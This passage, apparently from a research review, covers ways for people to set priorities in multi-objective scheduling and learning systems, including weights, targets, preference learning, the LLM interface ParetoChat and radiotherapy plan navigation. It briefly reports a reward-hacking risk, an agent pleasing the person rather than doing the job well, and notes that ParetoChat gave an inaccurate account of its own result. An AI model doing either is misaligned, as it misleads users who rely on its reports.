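If a dispatcher thinks the vans are using too much power, an interface for changing priorities has to turn that opinion into a scalarisation, the rule that the program that schedules the couriers uses to combine the scores into one number. The table compares six ways of doing this.

| Input | What the person gives | How it becomes a scalarisation |
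|---|---|---|
| Weights | A number for each objective, often set with a slider | The system maximises the weighted sum |
| Target values | A desired score on each objective | The system picks the option whose worst shortfall is smallest |
| Sorting | For each objective, whether it should improve, stay the same or may get worse | The system sets limits on some objectives and improves the others |
| Pairs | The better of two options, several times over | The system fits a formula to the answers |
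| Plain language | A request in the person's own words | A language model picks a rule and fills in the numbers |
| Reactions | Nothing deliberate | The system estimates from a face or voice how to change the weights |

### Why weights mislead

A slider is easy to build, and every position on it is a valid request. Clinicians already use sliders to plan radiotherapy. But the distance a slider moves is a poor guide to how much the result will change. In the first section's example, moving the weight on delivery from 0.40 to 0.65 leaves the couriers on schedule B, while moving it from 0.65 to 0.70 switches them to A.

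The long move almost triples the value of a delivery point, from 0.67 to 1.86 points of energy, without changing the schedule. The schedule changes with the short move, which raises the value only to 2.33. A dispatcher who moves the slider a quarter of its length and sees no change may think it is broken, or push it further than they meant to.

A weight is also hard to choose when the objectives have different units. *Multi-Objective Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (Wan, Zhang and Song, 2020) describes a tool that helps officials choose measures during an epidemic by adding the number of new infections to the economic cost multiplied by a weight. Wan and colleagues think officials can choose this weight if both terms share a unit, for instance if the economic cost represents the harm to public health from lost income. Otherwise, they call the choice difficult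 and sometimes unrealistic. The weights in their experiments range from about 0.01 to 40 on an exponential scale, so most of them would be close together at one end of a linear slider.

The truck from the earlier section avoids this difficulty because its designers measured all three objectives in euros. A designer can also label the slider with results instead of weights, as Jin and colleagues' correction in effect does in their port system. However, if the system maximises a weighted sum, better labels cannot make it choose schedule C.

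### Naming targets and sorting objectives

A person can instead say what scores they would like. In the *reference-point method*, which the Polish researcher Andrzej Wierzbicki developed around 1980, the system looks for the option that maximises

minᵢ *w*ᵢ ( Vᵢ(π) − *t*ᵢ )

Here *t*ᵢ is the target for objective *i*, and Vᵢ(π) is the score that policy π earns on it. For each policy, the rule finds the objective on which the policy does worst relative to the target. It then picks the policy whose worst result is best. The full version adds a small term to break ties. The rule resembles the Tchebycheff rule from the first section, but uses the person's target in place of the ideal point.

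Suppose the dispatcher asks for 6 on delivery and 8 on energy, with equal weights. No schedule achieves both. A falls short by 6 on energy, B by 2 on energy, C by 1 on each, and D by 3 on delivery, so the rule picks C. Reymond and colleagues' network, which also takes a desired result, may behave unpredictably if the request is impossible. The reference-point method compares real options, so an impossible target still leads to a usable schedule. If the target is too modest, the method exceeds it. For example, a request for 7 on delivery and 5 on energy gives B, which scores one point higher on both.

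Even with targets, the result depends on the units used for each objective. If the dispatcher asks for the best score on each objective, 10 and 9, the rule picks B, whose worst shortfall is 3. If the company records energy in units half as large, the same request becomes 10 and 18. B's worst shortfall is now 6 and C's is 5, so the rule picks C. Programs therefore usually rescale the objectives before comparing shortfalls.

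*NIMBUS*, a method by the Finnish researchers Kaisa Miettinen and Marko Mäkelä, starts from an existing solution and asks the person to sort the objectives. Each one goes into one of five classes:

- it should improve as much as possible;
- it should improve until it reaches a stated level;
- it should stay at least as good as it is now;
- it may get worse, down to a stated limit;
- it may change freely for the time being.

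Suppose the couriers are on schedule B, which scores 8 on delivery and 6 on energy. The dispatcher puts energy in the first class and says that delivery may fall to 5. This limit excludes D, which scores only 3 on delivery, and A would make energy worse. C scores higher on energy than B, so the method picks C. If the dispatcher lets delivery change freely, the method picks D. If they keep delivery at 8, the method stays with B, because B is Pareto-optimal.

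Sorting objectives works well when people change their minds during use, because they can react to the current result without knowing the whole range of options. If they let an objective worsen, they still have to choose a number for how much, without knowing how far each extra point of sacrifice would improve the others.

### Choosing between pairs

People can compare two options without giving any numbers. With the four schedules, two comparisons can be enough to find the best one. If a dispatcher's preferences fit a weighted sum, preferring B to A means their weight on delivery is below 0.667, and preferring B to D means it is above 0.375. B is the best schedule for any weight between those values, so the exact weight doesn't matter.

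It may also turn out that no weight fits the answers. A dispatcher whose contract requires 7 points of energy would prefer C to both B and D, but no weight produces both preferences. A program that assumes a weighted sum would have to treat one of those answers as a mistake.

*Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, describes a method that uses such comparisons while an agent is still training. The paper argues that people often do not know what they want until they have seen different behaviours, and that too many finished policies can overwhelm them. An earlier version with the same title (Li and Guo, 2024) explains the procedure in detail.

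Training begins without any questions. The program trains a group of policies in parallel, each with its own weights, spaced evenly over the whole range. Li and Guo found that asking questions at the start didn't work, because the first policies are so poor that comparing them can mislead the person. After this stage, the program shows the person one pair of policies per round, and the person answers that the first is better, worse or about the same. The first few pairs are random. Later, the program picks the two policies with the highest values of

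μ(π) + α √( σ(π) · *n* / *n*_π )

Here μ(π) is the program's current estimate of how much the person likes policy π, and σ(π) is its uncertainty about that estimate. The number of questions so far is *n*, and *n*_π is the number that involved π. The formula favours policies that the person probably likes and policies that the program has little information about, and α sets the balance between the two.

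The answers train a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates how much the person would like any combination of scores. Unlike a weighted sum, this model can represent a preference for C. The program then shifts the training weights towards combinations with high estimates, trains the policies further and asks the person again. If training uses weighted sums, as in the version Li and Guo describe, the program can learn that someone likes C and still be unable to produce it. They note that their procedure would also work with other ways of combining the scores into a single number.

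In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, the 2026 version found ways of moving that matched human preferences, such as running like a dog, after a few interactions. The researchers also compared it with eight other algorithms on seven simulated robot tasks and on the design of a system of small power grids. These comparisons between algorithms cannot show whether people find it easier to choose between two options than to set sliders or targets.

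The method saves computation by concentrating on the trade-offs one person likes, which makes it less suitable for changing priorities later. If the robot's owner later wants it to save as much energy as possible, the program may have trained few policies of that kind. The conditioned policies described earlier are better suited to such changes because their training also covers trade-offs that people may never ask for, though this takes more computation.

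### Asking in plain language

People need the least preparation when they can say what they want in plain language, but the system then has the most interpreting to do. One example in *Promptable Behaviors* (2024) is a household robot that has to find an apple in the kitchen without making noise because a child is asleep. A program has to work out that quietness now matters more, and by how much, before it can give the robot's policy a set of weights.

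ParetoChat, the language-model interface for planning problems that Ceyhan developed, separates interpretation from calculation. A session runs in a loop:

1. The user types a message, and a language model decides whether it asks for a new solution, comments on the last one or asks for a summary.
2. If the user wants a new solution, the language model translates the request into a scalarisation. It can choose weights, targets, limits or an order of priority, and it has access to the earlier requests and results.
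3. An ordinary optimisation program solves the problem with that scalarisation. The language model does not compute the solution.
4. The language model presents the result, explains which scalarisation produced it and asks for feedback.
5. The program stores the request, the scalarisation and the result, so that the user can refer back to them.

If the solution repeats an earlier one, the system tries up to three times to find a different one. The user cannot add objectives or change the rules of the problem.

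Ceyhan demonstrates the loop on a small delivery problem with 14 possible plans, which the user can't see. Each plan has a total cost and an average delivery time, and lower is better for both.

| What the user asked for | How the system translated it | Cost | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solution that balances both objectives equally | Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 | €9,000 | 36 minutes |
| A delivery time around 30 minutes | A target value | €25,000 | 34 minutes |
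| Something in between, because the cost rose too much | Weights of 0.5 and 0.5, with limits set by the first two results | €14,000 | 35 minutes |

After three requests, none of which specified a weight, the user was content with the plan, saved it and asked for a summary.

Weighting cost and time "equally" requires a scale for comparing them, and the system chose that scale for the user. The optimisation program rescales each objective by its range, which is €96,000 for cost and 20 minutes for time. Equal weights therefore make one minute worth €4,800. Going from the first plan to the third saves a minute for €5,000, slightly more than a minute is worth on this scale, so the program picked the €9,000 plan.

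Two of the 14 plans affect this exchange rate even though nobody should choose them. One costs €101,000 and takes 30 minutes, although another plan takes the same time for €100,000. The other takes 50 minutes and costs €5,000, although another plan takes 49 minutes at the same price. Without these two, the ranges would be €95,000 and 19 minutes, a minute would be worth exactly €5,000, and the first and third plans would tie. Without any rescaling, equal weights would make a minute worth one euro, and the program would pick a plan that costs €5,000.50 and takes 39 minutes.

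In the second exchange, ParetoChat replied that it had searched for a delivery time as close as possible to 30 minutes. A plan with exactly 30 minutes existed, at €100,000, but the reference-point method also counts how far the cost is from its target. With targets of €9,000 and 30 minutes, for example, it prefers the 34-minute plan. Most people would probably welcome this, since that plan costs €75,000 less and takes only four minutes longer. But the reply gave the user the false impression that 34 minutes was the closest available.

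### How ParetoChat compares with older methods

Ceyhan tested ParetoChat against a reference-point method and NIMBUS, using the versions in DESDEO, an open-source package. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, simulated the users. Each simulated user had a formula for scoring solutions. It could look up the score of any solution it received but could not see the formula, so it had to discover its preferences by trial and error. It could make at most 15 requests per session.

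Three of the four tasks were knapsack problems with two, three or four objectives, which involve choosing items that fit a weight limit. The fourth, a set-partitioning problem, is similar to assigning orders to couriers. Each method ran 30 times on each task. The table shows the results when the hidden formula was a weighted sum. The gap is 0% if the user ended up with the best Pareto-optimal solution and 100% if they ended up with the worst.

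| Task | Solutions reviewed: NIMBUS | Solutions reviewed: reference point | Solutions reviewed: ParetoChat | Gap: NIMBUS | Gap: reference point | Gap: ParetoChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, 2 objectives | 14.0 | 13.3 | 5.3 | 1.0% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Knapsack, 3 objectives | 17.8 | 18.1 | 6.1 | 6.4% | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Knapsack, 4 objectives | 14.8 | 19.5 | 5.6 | 6.2% | 1.6% | 6.5% |
| Set partitioning, 2 objectives | 10.5 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

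ParetoChat's users reviewed far fewer solutions and did about as well on the two-objective tasks, but the reference-point method was clearly better with three or four objectives. When the hidden formula penalised large shortfalls more heavily than a weighted sum would, ParetoChat had the largest gap on all four tasks. With three objectives, its gap was 3.3%, compared with 0.7% for the reference-point method.

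Users of all three methods made about six to nine requests per session, so the lower number of solutions doesn't mean shorter conversations. ParetoChat returns one solution per request, while the other two can return several. Ceyhan uses the number of solutions to estimate mental effort, but comparing four solutions side by side may be easier than remembering four from separate replies.

When Ceyhan told the simulated user to make at least 15 requests, the number of runs that found the best solution for three objectives rose from 1 to 9 out of 30, and the gap fell to 1.7%. The total time ParetoChat spent on replies rose from under five minutes per session to eleven. Even in the shorter sessions, each reply took around 40 seconds, which is acceptable for planning the next day's shift but less so for a dispatcher making changes during a shift.

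The simulation probably favours ParetoChat in at least two ways. The same language model wrote the user's requests and interpreted them, so misunderstandings may be rarer than with real users. The objectives in the test problems also had similar scales, so the test left out the problem with units shown in the delivery example.

People are also unlikely to have a fixed formula for what they like. Ceyhan cites Pekka Korhonen and Jyrki Wallenius, who reported in the 1990s that decision-makers return to options they had rejected, make mistakes and learn their preferences as they go. They often stop after a few rounds, perhaps because they are tired, and their choice can depend on where the search started. Other researchers have tested interactive methods with people, as in the early experiment with students and managers described in the first section, but nobody has yet reported such a test of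 ParetoChat.

### When the translation goes wrong

Ceyhan also used ParetoChat on past courier assignments at Just Eat Takeaway.com, where it could only use weights and orders of priority because the company's software didn't support targets or limits. The company tried to reduce three totals, each measured in minutes: the delay in picking up orders, the delay in delivering them, and the time couriers spend travelling to pick them up.

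In one case with 449 orders and 284 couriers, the user asked for the lowest possible delivery delay. The language model gave delay a weight of 0.8 and the other two objectives 0.1 each, which produced a delay of 288 minutes. The user asked it to go lower and report the minimum, but it used the same weights and returned the same plan. When the user repeated the request, the model raised the weight on delay to 0.9 and reached 285 minutes.

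This request called for a *lexicographic* order rather than a weighted sum. A lexicographic order optimizes one objective first and uses the others only to break ties. In a weighted sum, even small weights on the other objectives influence the result, so the user can't tell whether the number is really the minimum. The language model used the lexicographic order only after the user asked for it by name, which few dispatchers would know to do. That run also gave 285 minutes, but with 10 minutes of pickup delay instead of 4, because the company's software does not always find the best plan.

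Optimising in lexicographic order can also satisfy a request too literally. When the user asked to minimise pickup delay, the plan had no pickup delay but 2,034 minutes of delivery delay and 853 minutes of travel. A balanced plan later had 4 minutes of pickup delay, 368 of delivery delay and 476 of travel. Few people who ask for less pickup delay would accept 1,666 more minutes of delivery delay to remove those last four minutes of pickup delay.

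A user's request for a plan "between" two earlier ones also caused difficulty. The language model chose intermediate weights, and the new plan fell between the two on delivery delay and travel time. But its pickup delay was 8 minutes, worse than the earlier plans' 4 and 5 minutes.

Ceyhan concludes that such a system has to show how it translated each request so that the user can correct it. ParetoChat does this in every reply. These explanations help only if they are accurate and the user understands the difference between a weight and an order of priority. The explanation in the reply about the 30-minute target was inaccurate.

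### Reading people's reactions

A system could also try to work out what people want without asking. The apologising agent in *AI apology* (Harland and colleagues, 2023) does this by watching for displeasure. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general design. The agent starts with a default policy, or with one that suited the same person before, and reads the person's face or tone of voice after each action to decide whether to switch policies.

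The hard part is deciding what a reaction was about. As one possible rule, Harland and colleagues suggest changing the weight on each objective by

Δᵢ = αᵢ ζ ( Rᵢ(observed) − Rᵢ(ideal) ) − τᵢ

Here ζ is the strength of the reaction, adjusted so that a typical reaction is zero. R(observed) is the reward the agent earned on the objective, and R(ideal) is the best reward for that objective. αᵢ sets how strongly the objective responds, and τᵢ is an activation threshold.

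Suppose the couriers are on schedule B, which scores 8 on delivery and 6 on energy, and the ideal scores are 10 and 9. The dispatcher frowns, which the system records as −1. With α at 0.1 and no threshold, the weight on delivery rises by 0.2 and the weight on energy by 0.3, because energy is further from its ideal. If the weights started out equal and are rescaled to add up to 1, the weight on delivery falls from 0.5 to 0.47. If the dispatcher was frowning about late parcels, the weights have moved in the wrong direction.

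The schedule also stays the same. If the dispatcher keeps frowning in the same way, the weight approaches 0.4 but never reaches 0.375, where D would take over, so the agent never leaves B. Harland and colleagues describe another option, in which the agent would move to the neighbouring policy in the indicated direction, so each reaction would have a visible effect. They expect the gradual changes to seem more stable to the user, but large changes would take longer.

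When an agent reads people's reactions, they do not have to stop and fill in a form. The system could also keep a profile for each person and switch when another one takes over. But the agent can correct unwanted behaviour only after the person has experienced it. Harland and colleagues therefore recommend combining the method with good predictions at the start, explanations of each change and some form of repair for harm already done. They also warn of reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing what people want, such as by pleasing the person instead of doing the job well. They present no experiments with the design.

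### Seeing the options before choosing

Many of the problems above arise because people have to state a preference without knowing what it will lead to. A chart of the Pareto front can help. If the dispatcher sees the four schedules plotted by delivery and energy, they can pick C without thinking about weights.

A two-axis chart can't show three or more objectives at once, so Ceyhan also uses a parallel-coordinate plot, which gives each objective its own vertical axis and draws each plan as a line crossing all of them. The plot stretches each axis to run from the lowest to the highest value found. In one courier case, the plans differed by at most 9 minutes in pickup delay but by 224 minutes in delivery delay, and both differences have the same height on the chart. A user who judges by eye would in effect treat one minute of pickup delay as equal to about 25 minutes of delivery delay, so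 the chart has the same problem with units.

A chart of average scores also hides uncertainty. The epidemic tool by Wan and colleagues adds forecasts. It is meant for officials who choose among three levels of restriction, and in the experiments they can revise the choice every seven days. Each time, the tool:

1. uses the latest case numbers to update its estimates of how fast the disease spreads under each level;
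2. finds the best policy for each of a range of weights on the economic cost;
3. simulates each policy many times, 1,000 in the demonstration, to predict infections, economic costs and future restrictions.

The officials see a graph of the expected infections and costs of each policy, with symbols showing the level of restriction each policy recommends now. For selected policies, they also see how infections and costs are likely to develop, with bands showing the uncertainty. In an example for Beijing on 10 February 2020, the three selected policies resembled strict suppression, milder mitigation and periodic lockdowns.

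This display deals with the slider's unevenness because its symbols show which weights lead to the same immediate decision. An official who is unsure between two weights with the same symbol doesn't need to choose yet. Unlike the table of courier schedules, the display also helps with changes made partway through, because every forecast starts from the current situation. But the forecasts assume that officials will keep to the same policy afterwards.

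A preview's accuracy depends on the model behind it. To check theirs, Wan and colleagues used data from the first 12 days of the outbreak in six Chinese cities, along with the restrictions each city later imposed, to predict confirmed cases up to day 120. The actual counts mostly fell within the model's 99% bands. The estimates of economic losses are much weaker, since the researchers based them on the drop in people's movements and offer them only as an illustration. They compared the policies with fixed rules in simulation but did not test the display with officials. They also think data cannot settle the final choice, and suggest that a committee or the public could discuss the options or vote on them.

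### Explaining why two policies differ

Scores and forecasts don't show how an agent gets its results. Two schedules could both score 8 on delivery and 6 on energy, while one spreads delays evenly across neighbourhoods and the other always serves the same one last. If the company has no objective for fairness between neighbourhoods, a chart of its objectives won't show the difference.

*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) describes two earlier methods for summarising agents for people. HIGHLIGHTS, from 2018, picks out important moments and shows what happened around them. Osika and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to agents with several objectives. Their method summarises a set of policies by their returns and their behaviour in important situations, to help a person choose among them.

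TREX aims to identify the behaviours responsible for a trade-off. For a given set of weights, it records the agent, cuts the recordings into pieces of 20 steps and groups similar pieces. It then trains one copy of the agent on all the recordings and other copies with a different group left out of each. If one of these copies does better on one objective and worse on another than the copy trained on everything, the omitted behaviour probably affects the balance between those objectives.

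One test agent was a simulated two-legged running robot, with speed and energy saving weighted equally. The program found three groups of behaviour. Higher scores are better on both objectives.

| Recordings used for training | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without group 1 (short, slow hops) | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without group 2 (long, fast strides) | 2,206 | 2,004 |
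| Without group 3 (long, fast strides) | 1,273 | 2,360 |

The effects of removing groups 1 and 3 match how their movements look. Removing the short hops of group 1 made the robot run 34% faster and save less energy, while removing the long strides of group 3 made it run 29% slower and save more. But Rajapakse and colleagues also describe the movements in group 2 as fast strides, and removing them made the robot faster. The visual description of a group may therefore miss what matters about it, and a user who relied on it for group 2 would predict the wrong effect.

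With a weight of 0.75 on speed, the program found six groups, but removing any one of them changed each score by less than 5%, so the method identified no behaviour that explained the trade-off. The explanations also describe a copy of the agent, which was about 10% slower than the original at equal weights.

Each explanation requires training another copy for every group of behaviour, so this training would have to happen before the dispatcher needs the explanation. Rajapakse and colleagues tested TREX on three simulated robots and judged the explanations by looking at the robots' movements. They did not test whether the explanations helped other people predict what the agent would do or choose between policies.

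## Do people decide better when they can adjust the priorities?

Adjustable priorities are useful only if they help people decide better, or equally well with less effort. Researchers have judged decisions by their score under the task's rules, by which results experts prefer, and by how much time and attention the decisions took.

The experiments below come from the supervision of unmanned vehicles and from radiotherapy. They used optimisation programs that compute plans for whatever priorities a person sets, not agents that have learned a policy.

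### Changing priorities during a mission

In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012), 30 people supervised four simulated vehicles: two surveillance aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. In two 20-minute missions, each person searched an area for ten hidden tanks and boats, tracked the ones they found and destroyed hostile ones when their orders allowed it. The participants were students and researchers with an average age of 21, and only one had military experience.

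The operators created search tasks on a map rather than steering the vehicles, and a planning program divided the tasks by auction. Each vehicle's bid reflected how much a task would improve its schedule, and the highest bid won. When the planner found a schedule at least 5% better than the current one, a button flashed green and a sound played. The operator could then compare the two schedules, try out changes, and accept or reject the proposal. Only the operator could identify targets and approve missile launches. Operators also received text messages with orders and questions throughout.

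Each participant used one of three versions of the planning screen, with ten people per version:

- *Fixed objective.* The planner assigned as many tasks as possible, favouring important ones and short delays between tasks. The operator could not change this.
- *One objective at a time.* The operator chose which of five quantities mattered most: area covered, the operator's own search tasks, targets tracked, hostile targets destroyed or fuel saved.
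- *Any combination.* The operator could tick as many of the five as they liked, and all the ticked ones counted equally.

Each quantity had a weight of 1 if the operator selected it and 0.05 if not. The exception was destroying targets, which had a weight of 0 unless selected, so the planner would never schedule an attack by itself. Clare and colleagues avoided finer settings because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value.

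In one of the two missions, the orders stayed the same throughout. In the other, they changed every five minutes, so the operators had a reason to make changes during the run.

| Minutes | Orders |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Cover as much area as possible to find new targets. Tracking is a low priority. Destroy nothing. |
| 5–10 | Search the southeast and southwest. Second, track the targets already found. Destroy nothing. |
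| 10–15 | Track all targets closely. Second, save fuel. Third, destroy hostile targets. |
| 15–20 | Destroy all hostile targets. |

### What the operators gained

The table compares each adjustable version with the fixed one. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the versions were equally good. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05.

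| Measure | One objective at a time | Any combination |
|---|---|---|
| Area searched, targets found, tracked and destroyed over the whole mission | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Targets found in the first five minutes of the changing mission | More (*p* = 0.012) | No significant difference |
| Correct answers to questions about the mission | No significant difference | More (*p* = 0.057) |
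| Unknown targets correctly relabelled after new intelligence | More (*p* = 0.019) | More (*p* = 0.003) |
| Reply to a message 235 seconds into the changing mission | Faster (*p* = 0.002) | Faster (*p* = 0.001) |
| Reply to a message 1,104 seconds into the changing mission | No significant difference | Faster (*p* = 0.022) |
| Operators' rating of their own performance | No significant difference | Higher (*p* < 0.001) |
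| Operators' confidence | No significant difference | Higher (*p* = 0.001) |
| Operators who destroyed a target against orders | 3 of 10 | None |

The questions and the relabelling measure *situational awareness*, an operator's grasp of what is going on. The reply times measure spare mental capacity, since an overloaded person takes longer to answer. Operators who could combine objectives did best on these measures. The extra control did not make them busier, as all three groups spent similar shares of the mission working and similar amounts of time on the planning screen, and reported being equally busy.

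Some of these results are weaker than they look in the table. The advantage in reply times appeared only in the changing mission, on two of its four timed prompts. For awareness and the self-ratings, the researchers analyzed the 60 missions as if each came from a different person, but 30 participants did two each. The researchers also ran many tests, so differences with p-values close to 0.05 may be due to chance.

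The lack of a difference in overall performance is also hard to interpret. With ten people per group, a standard test reliably detects only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The overall scores also cover all 20 minutes, while the orders changed every five minutes. An operator who obeyed the first order and neglected tracking would lose points for tracking, so someone could follow the changing priorities better and still not score higher.

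The number of targets found in the first five minutes is a fairer test, because operators were under orders to find new ones then. Operators who could choose only one objective found the most, probably because their screen suited an order with one main aim. Operators with checkboxes could have got the same planner by ticking only area coverage, yet they found no more targets than the group with no control. Having to choose one objective may have helped people commit to the order. The paper does not report a similar gain on its other measures of following orders, such as the area covered in the same five minutes.

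The one-objective screen worked badly when the orders listed several aims. Its users changed the objective an average of 28.3 times per mission, about once every 42 seconds, while those who could combine objectives made 12.4 changes, about one every 97 seconds. Four of the ten complained in writing about being limited to one choice.

Three of them also destroyed a hostile target in the first ten minutes, though their orders forbade it. Each had to select destruction as the objective and then approve the launch. If three rule-breakers were spread at random among the 30 participants, all three would fall in the same group about 9% of the time, so the pattern is suggestive but not conclusive. Clare and colleagues suspect that frequent changes made errors more likely, but they also mention inexperience, too little training and poor design.

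Operators who could combine objectives rated their own performance highest, although their mission scores were no better. They were not significantly more satisfied with the planner's schedules either. One wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Letting people choose what the planner optimises does not show them how it turns that choice into a schedule, and these participants knew little about how the program worked.

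The experiment does not isolate the effect of adjusting the weights, because the fixed planner also used a different formula. All the groups also did better in the changing mission, finding 11% more targets, even though one group could not pass the new orders on to the planner. Clare and colleagues suggest that the new orders may have helped simply by reminding people of their goals.

### Higher ratings but lower scores

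In a smaller experiment by Forest, Kahn and colleagues (2007), which Clare and colleagues describe, participants liked having control but scored worse when they had it. Six people planned missions for several unmanned aircraft before take-off. The program took 20 to 30 seconds to search for a plan, and the whole process could last 15 minutes. In some versions, participants could change the weights on five factors: the total value of the targets, risk, the share of missiles used, distance and mission time. The instructions encouraged them to aim for high target value and a short mission.

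The best plans by target value and time alone came from a version in which participants could not change the weights. But participants rated the version with the most control highest, found adjusting the weights more intuitive, and trusted the resulting plans more.

Participants said afterwards that they had decided for themselves how much risk to accept and had considered more than value and time. This explains their lower scores but does not show whether their choices were right. Suppose a courier company judges its dispatcher only on deliveries, and the dispatcher picks schedule B, which scores 8, over schedule A, which scores 10, because B leaves more charge in the vans. The choice looks like a mistake on the company's measure, but if the vans would have run out of charge on schedule A, the measure was incomplete.

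The criteria in Forest's experiment may well have been incomplete, since few commanders would ignore the risk of losing aircraft. But the participants may also have been too cautious, or may have pursued aims they hadn't been given. Simulating the chosen plans with losses included would have helped to settle this, as would asking experienced commanders to compare the plans without knowing how they were made. With only six participants, even the ranking of the interfaces is uncertain.

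Clare and colleagues cite Howe and others, who built a scheduler for the US Air Force's satellite control network. Howe's group argued that a planning program's formula, written in advance, cannot easily capture everything a person wants, because people probably don't combine factors in a simple weighted sum and the program lacks some of the information they have. Their scheduler recommended a plan even when none could satisfy every constraint, and the user could then correct it or make room for emergencies.

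Clare and colleagues avoided the mismatch in Forest's experiment by giving operators objectives that closely matched the measures they would be judged on. This made the scoring clearer, but it also removed one possible benefit of human control. Operators who noticed something the designers had left out, such as bad weather over one area, could still create search tasks or reject a schedule, but they couldn't add an objective for it.

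Another study they cite, by Cummings and Bruni, measured planning effort instead. Participants chose and ranked the criteria for a program that allocated resources, and could then edit its solution. They did about as well as people using a more manual method but needed significantly fewer steps. The comparison shows that a program that accepts priorities can save steps over the more manual method, but not how a program with fixed priorities would have done. The participants also did not have to decide within seconds.

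### Choosing a radiotherapy plan

The evidence from radiotherapy is stronger because physicians judge complete treatment plans. In intensity-modulated radiotherapy, a machine aims beams at a tumour from several directions and varies the strength across each beam. Raising the dose to the tumour often raises the dose to the organs beside it. Usually, the physician writes a prescription, and a planner (a dosimetrist or medical physicist) adjusts an optimisation program until it produces an acceptable plan. The physician then approves the plan or sends it back.

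*Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning* (Craft, 2013) reviews an alternative called *Pareto surface navigation*. Before anyone chooses, the program computes a set of Pareto-optimal plans by optimising different weighted sums of the objectives. The software used in later experiments must compute at least one more plan than there are objectives, and by default it computes about four per objective, or around 36 for nine objectives. The physician or planner then moves a slider for each objective, and the program blends the stored plans and immediately updates the picture of the dose.

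Blending works because doses add up, so delivering half of each of two plans gives the average of their doses. The sliders are also easier to understand than sliders that set weights, because the person sees how each movement changes the dose to the tumour and the organs.

In *Improved Planning Time and Plan Quality Through Multicriteria Optimization for Intensity-Modulated Radiotherapy*, Craft, Hong and colleagues (2011) compared navigation with standard planning for ten patients, five with brain tumours and five with pancreatic cancer. Planning took 12 minutes on average with navigation and 135 minutes without it. Physicians spent more time with navigation (8.6 minutes compared with 4.8) because they made choices that planners would otherwise have made. In a blind comparison, the treating physicians preferred the navigated plans.

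Other studies found similar benefits. Wala, Craft and colleagues replanned nine prostate cases with navigation software (*Maximizing dosimetric benefits of IMRT in the treatment of localized prostate cancer*, 2013). Two oncologists who did not know the source of each plan rated all nine new plans above those the hospital had approved, although both sets covered the target equally well. Kierkels, Visser and colleagues had novices use the software to plan treatment for 20 patients with head and neck cancer (*Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners to efficiently produce high quality treatment*, 2015). Two specialists rated these plans and the conventional ones blind, and the study concludes that the novices' plans were of high quality.

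Faster planning can involve a trade-off. In *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy*, a study of radiotherapy planning for stomach cancer, multicriteria optimization cut the median active planning time from 90.8 to 37.3 minutes. All the plans met clinical requirements, but those made with this method spread the dose less evenly over the target.

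Wala and colleagues and Kierkels and colleagues each compared plans from two different programs, so the better plans may reflect better optimisation as well as human control. Scripts can also produce such plans without anyone moving sliders. *Validation of knowledge‐based and multicriterial optimization assistive auto‐planning algorithms for prostate VMAT* tested two scripts on 18 cases. The first took about 25 minutes to reach an acceptable plan and succeeded in 78% of cases. The second, which drew on plans for earlier patients, took about 27 minutes and succeeded in 72%. Automation can therefore do much of the planning, but some cases still needed human attention.

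### Who should move the sliders?

Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017), in *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, come closer to isolating the effect of the physician's own choices. Dosimetrists had already used navigation software to make plans for 12 brain tumour and 10 prostate cancer patients. Physicians who had treated the patients made new plans by moving the sliders, using the same beam directions and without seeing the original plans. Both sets of plans came from similar software, so the main difference was who chose the trade-off.

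The physicians chose different trade-offs. For prostate cancer, they exposed less of the bladder and rectum to high doses but covered less of the safety margin around the target. In the brain cases, they accepted a higher maximum dose to the brainstem and tended to give the tumour more radiation. One physician exceeded a brainstem dose limit to treat the tumour better. Müller and colleagues note that dosimetrists usually respect such limits, while physicians don't always keep to their own standard prescriptions when they have to compromise.

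Two weeks later, physicians compared each pair of plans without knowing which was which.

| Cases | Judge | Preferred the physician's plan | Preferred the dosimetrist's plan | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 brain tumours | Physician who made the new plan | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 prostate cancers | Physician who made the new plan | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 prostate cancers | Another physician | 5 | 3 | 2 |

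The physicians who had moved the sliders preferred their own plan in 5 of 22 cases and the dosimetrist's in 12. This suggests that direct control improved plan quality little, if at all. It doesn't show that the dosimetrists chose better, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 14% of the time if the physicians were equally likely to prefer either plan. Müller and colleagues attribute the lack of clear improvement to the planners' experience and their knowledge of what their physicians wanted. The physicians had little training with the sliders.

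The judges considered every plan clinically acceptable but disagreed about which was better. In the ten prostate cases, one judge preferred the physician's plan twice and the other five times. Müller and colleagues suggest that a recent experience, such as seeing a patient suffer a particular side effect, can change a physician's view of a trade-off. Blind comparison keeps people from favouring their own work, but it cannot provide a single correct answer when experts value the outcomes differently.

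The sliders saved the physicians time on brain tumours but not on prostate cancer. For prostate cancer, they spent an average of 10 minutes moving the sliders, compared with about 7 minutes communicating with planners and reviewing plans in the usual process. For the more complex brain tumours, they took 16 minutes, compared with an estimated 20 to 25. The planners would save up to about 20 minutes on a prostate case and 55 on a brain case, because they would not have to navigate or set up the optimisation by hand.

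These savings are approximate because the researchers recorded the physicians' navigation times but estimated the usual times from staff interviews. The paper also uses times from the second half to calculate the savings, when the physicians averaged 7 minutes on prostate cases, down from 13 in the first half.

Physicians also said they understood the trade-offs better after seeing one dose rise as another fell. Müller and colleagues think this could help physicians write clearer prescriptions even if planners keep moving the sliders. The study did not test whether their later prescriptions improved.

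### When the preview differs from the result

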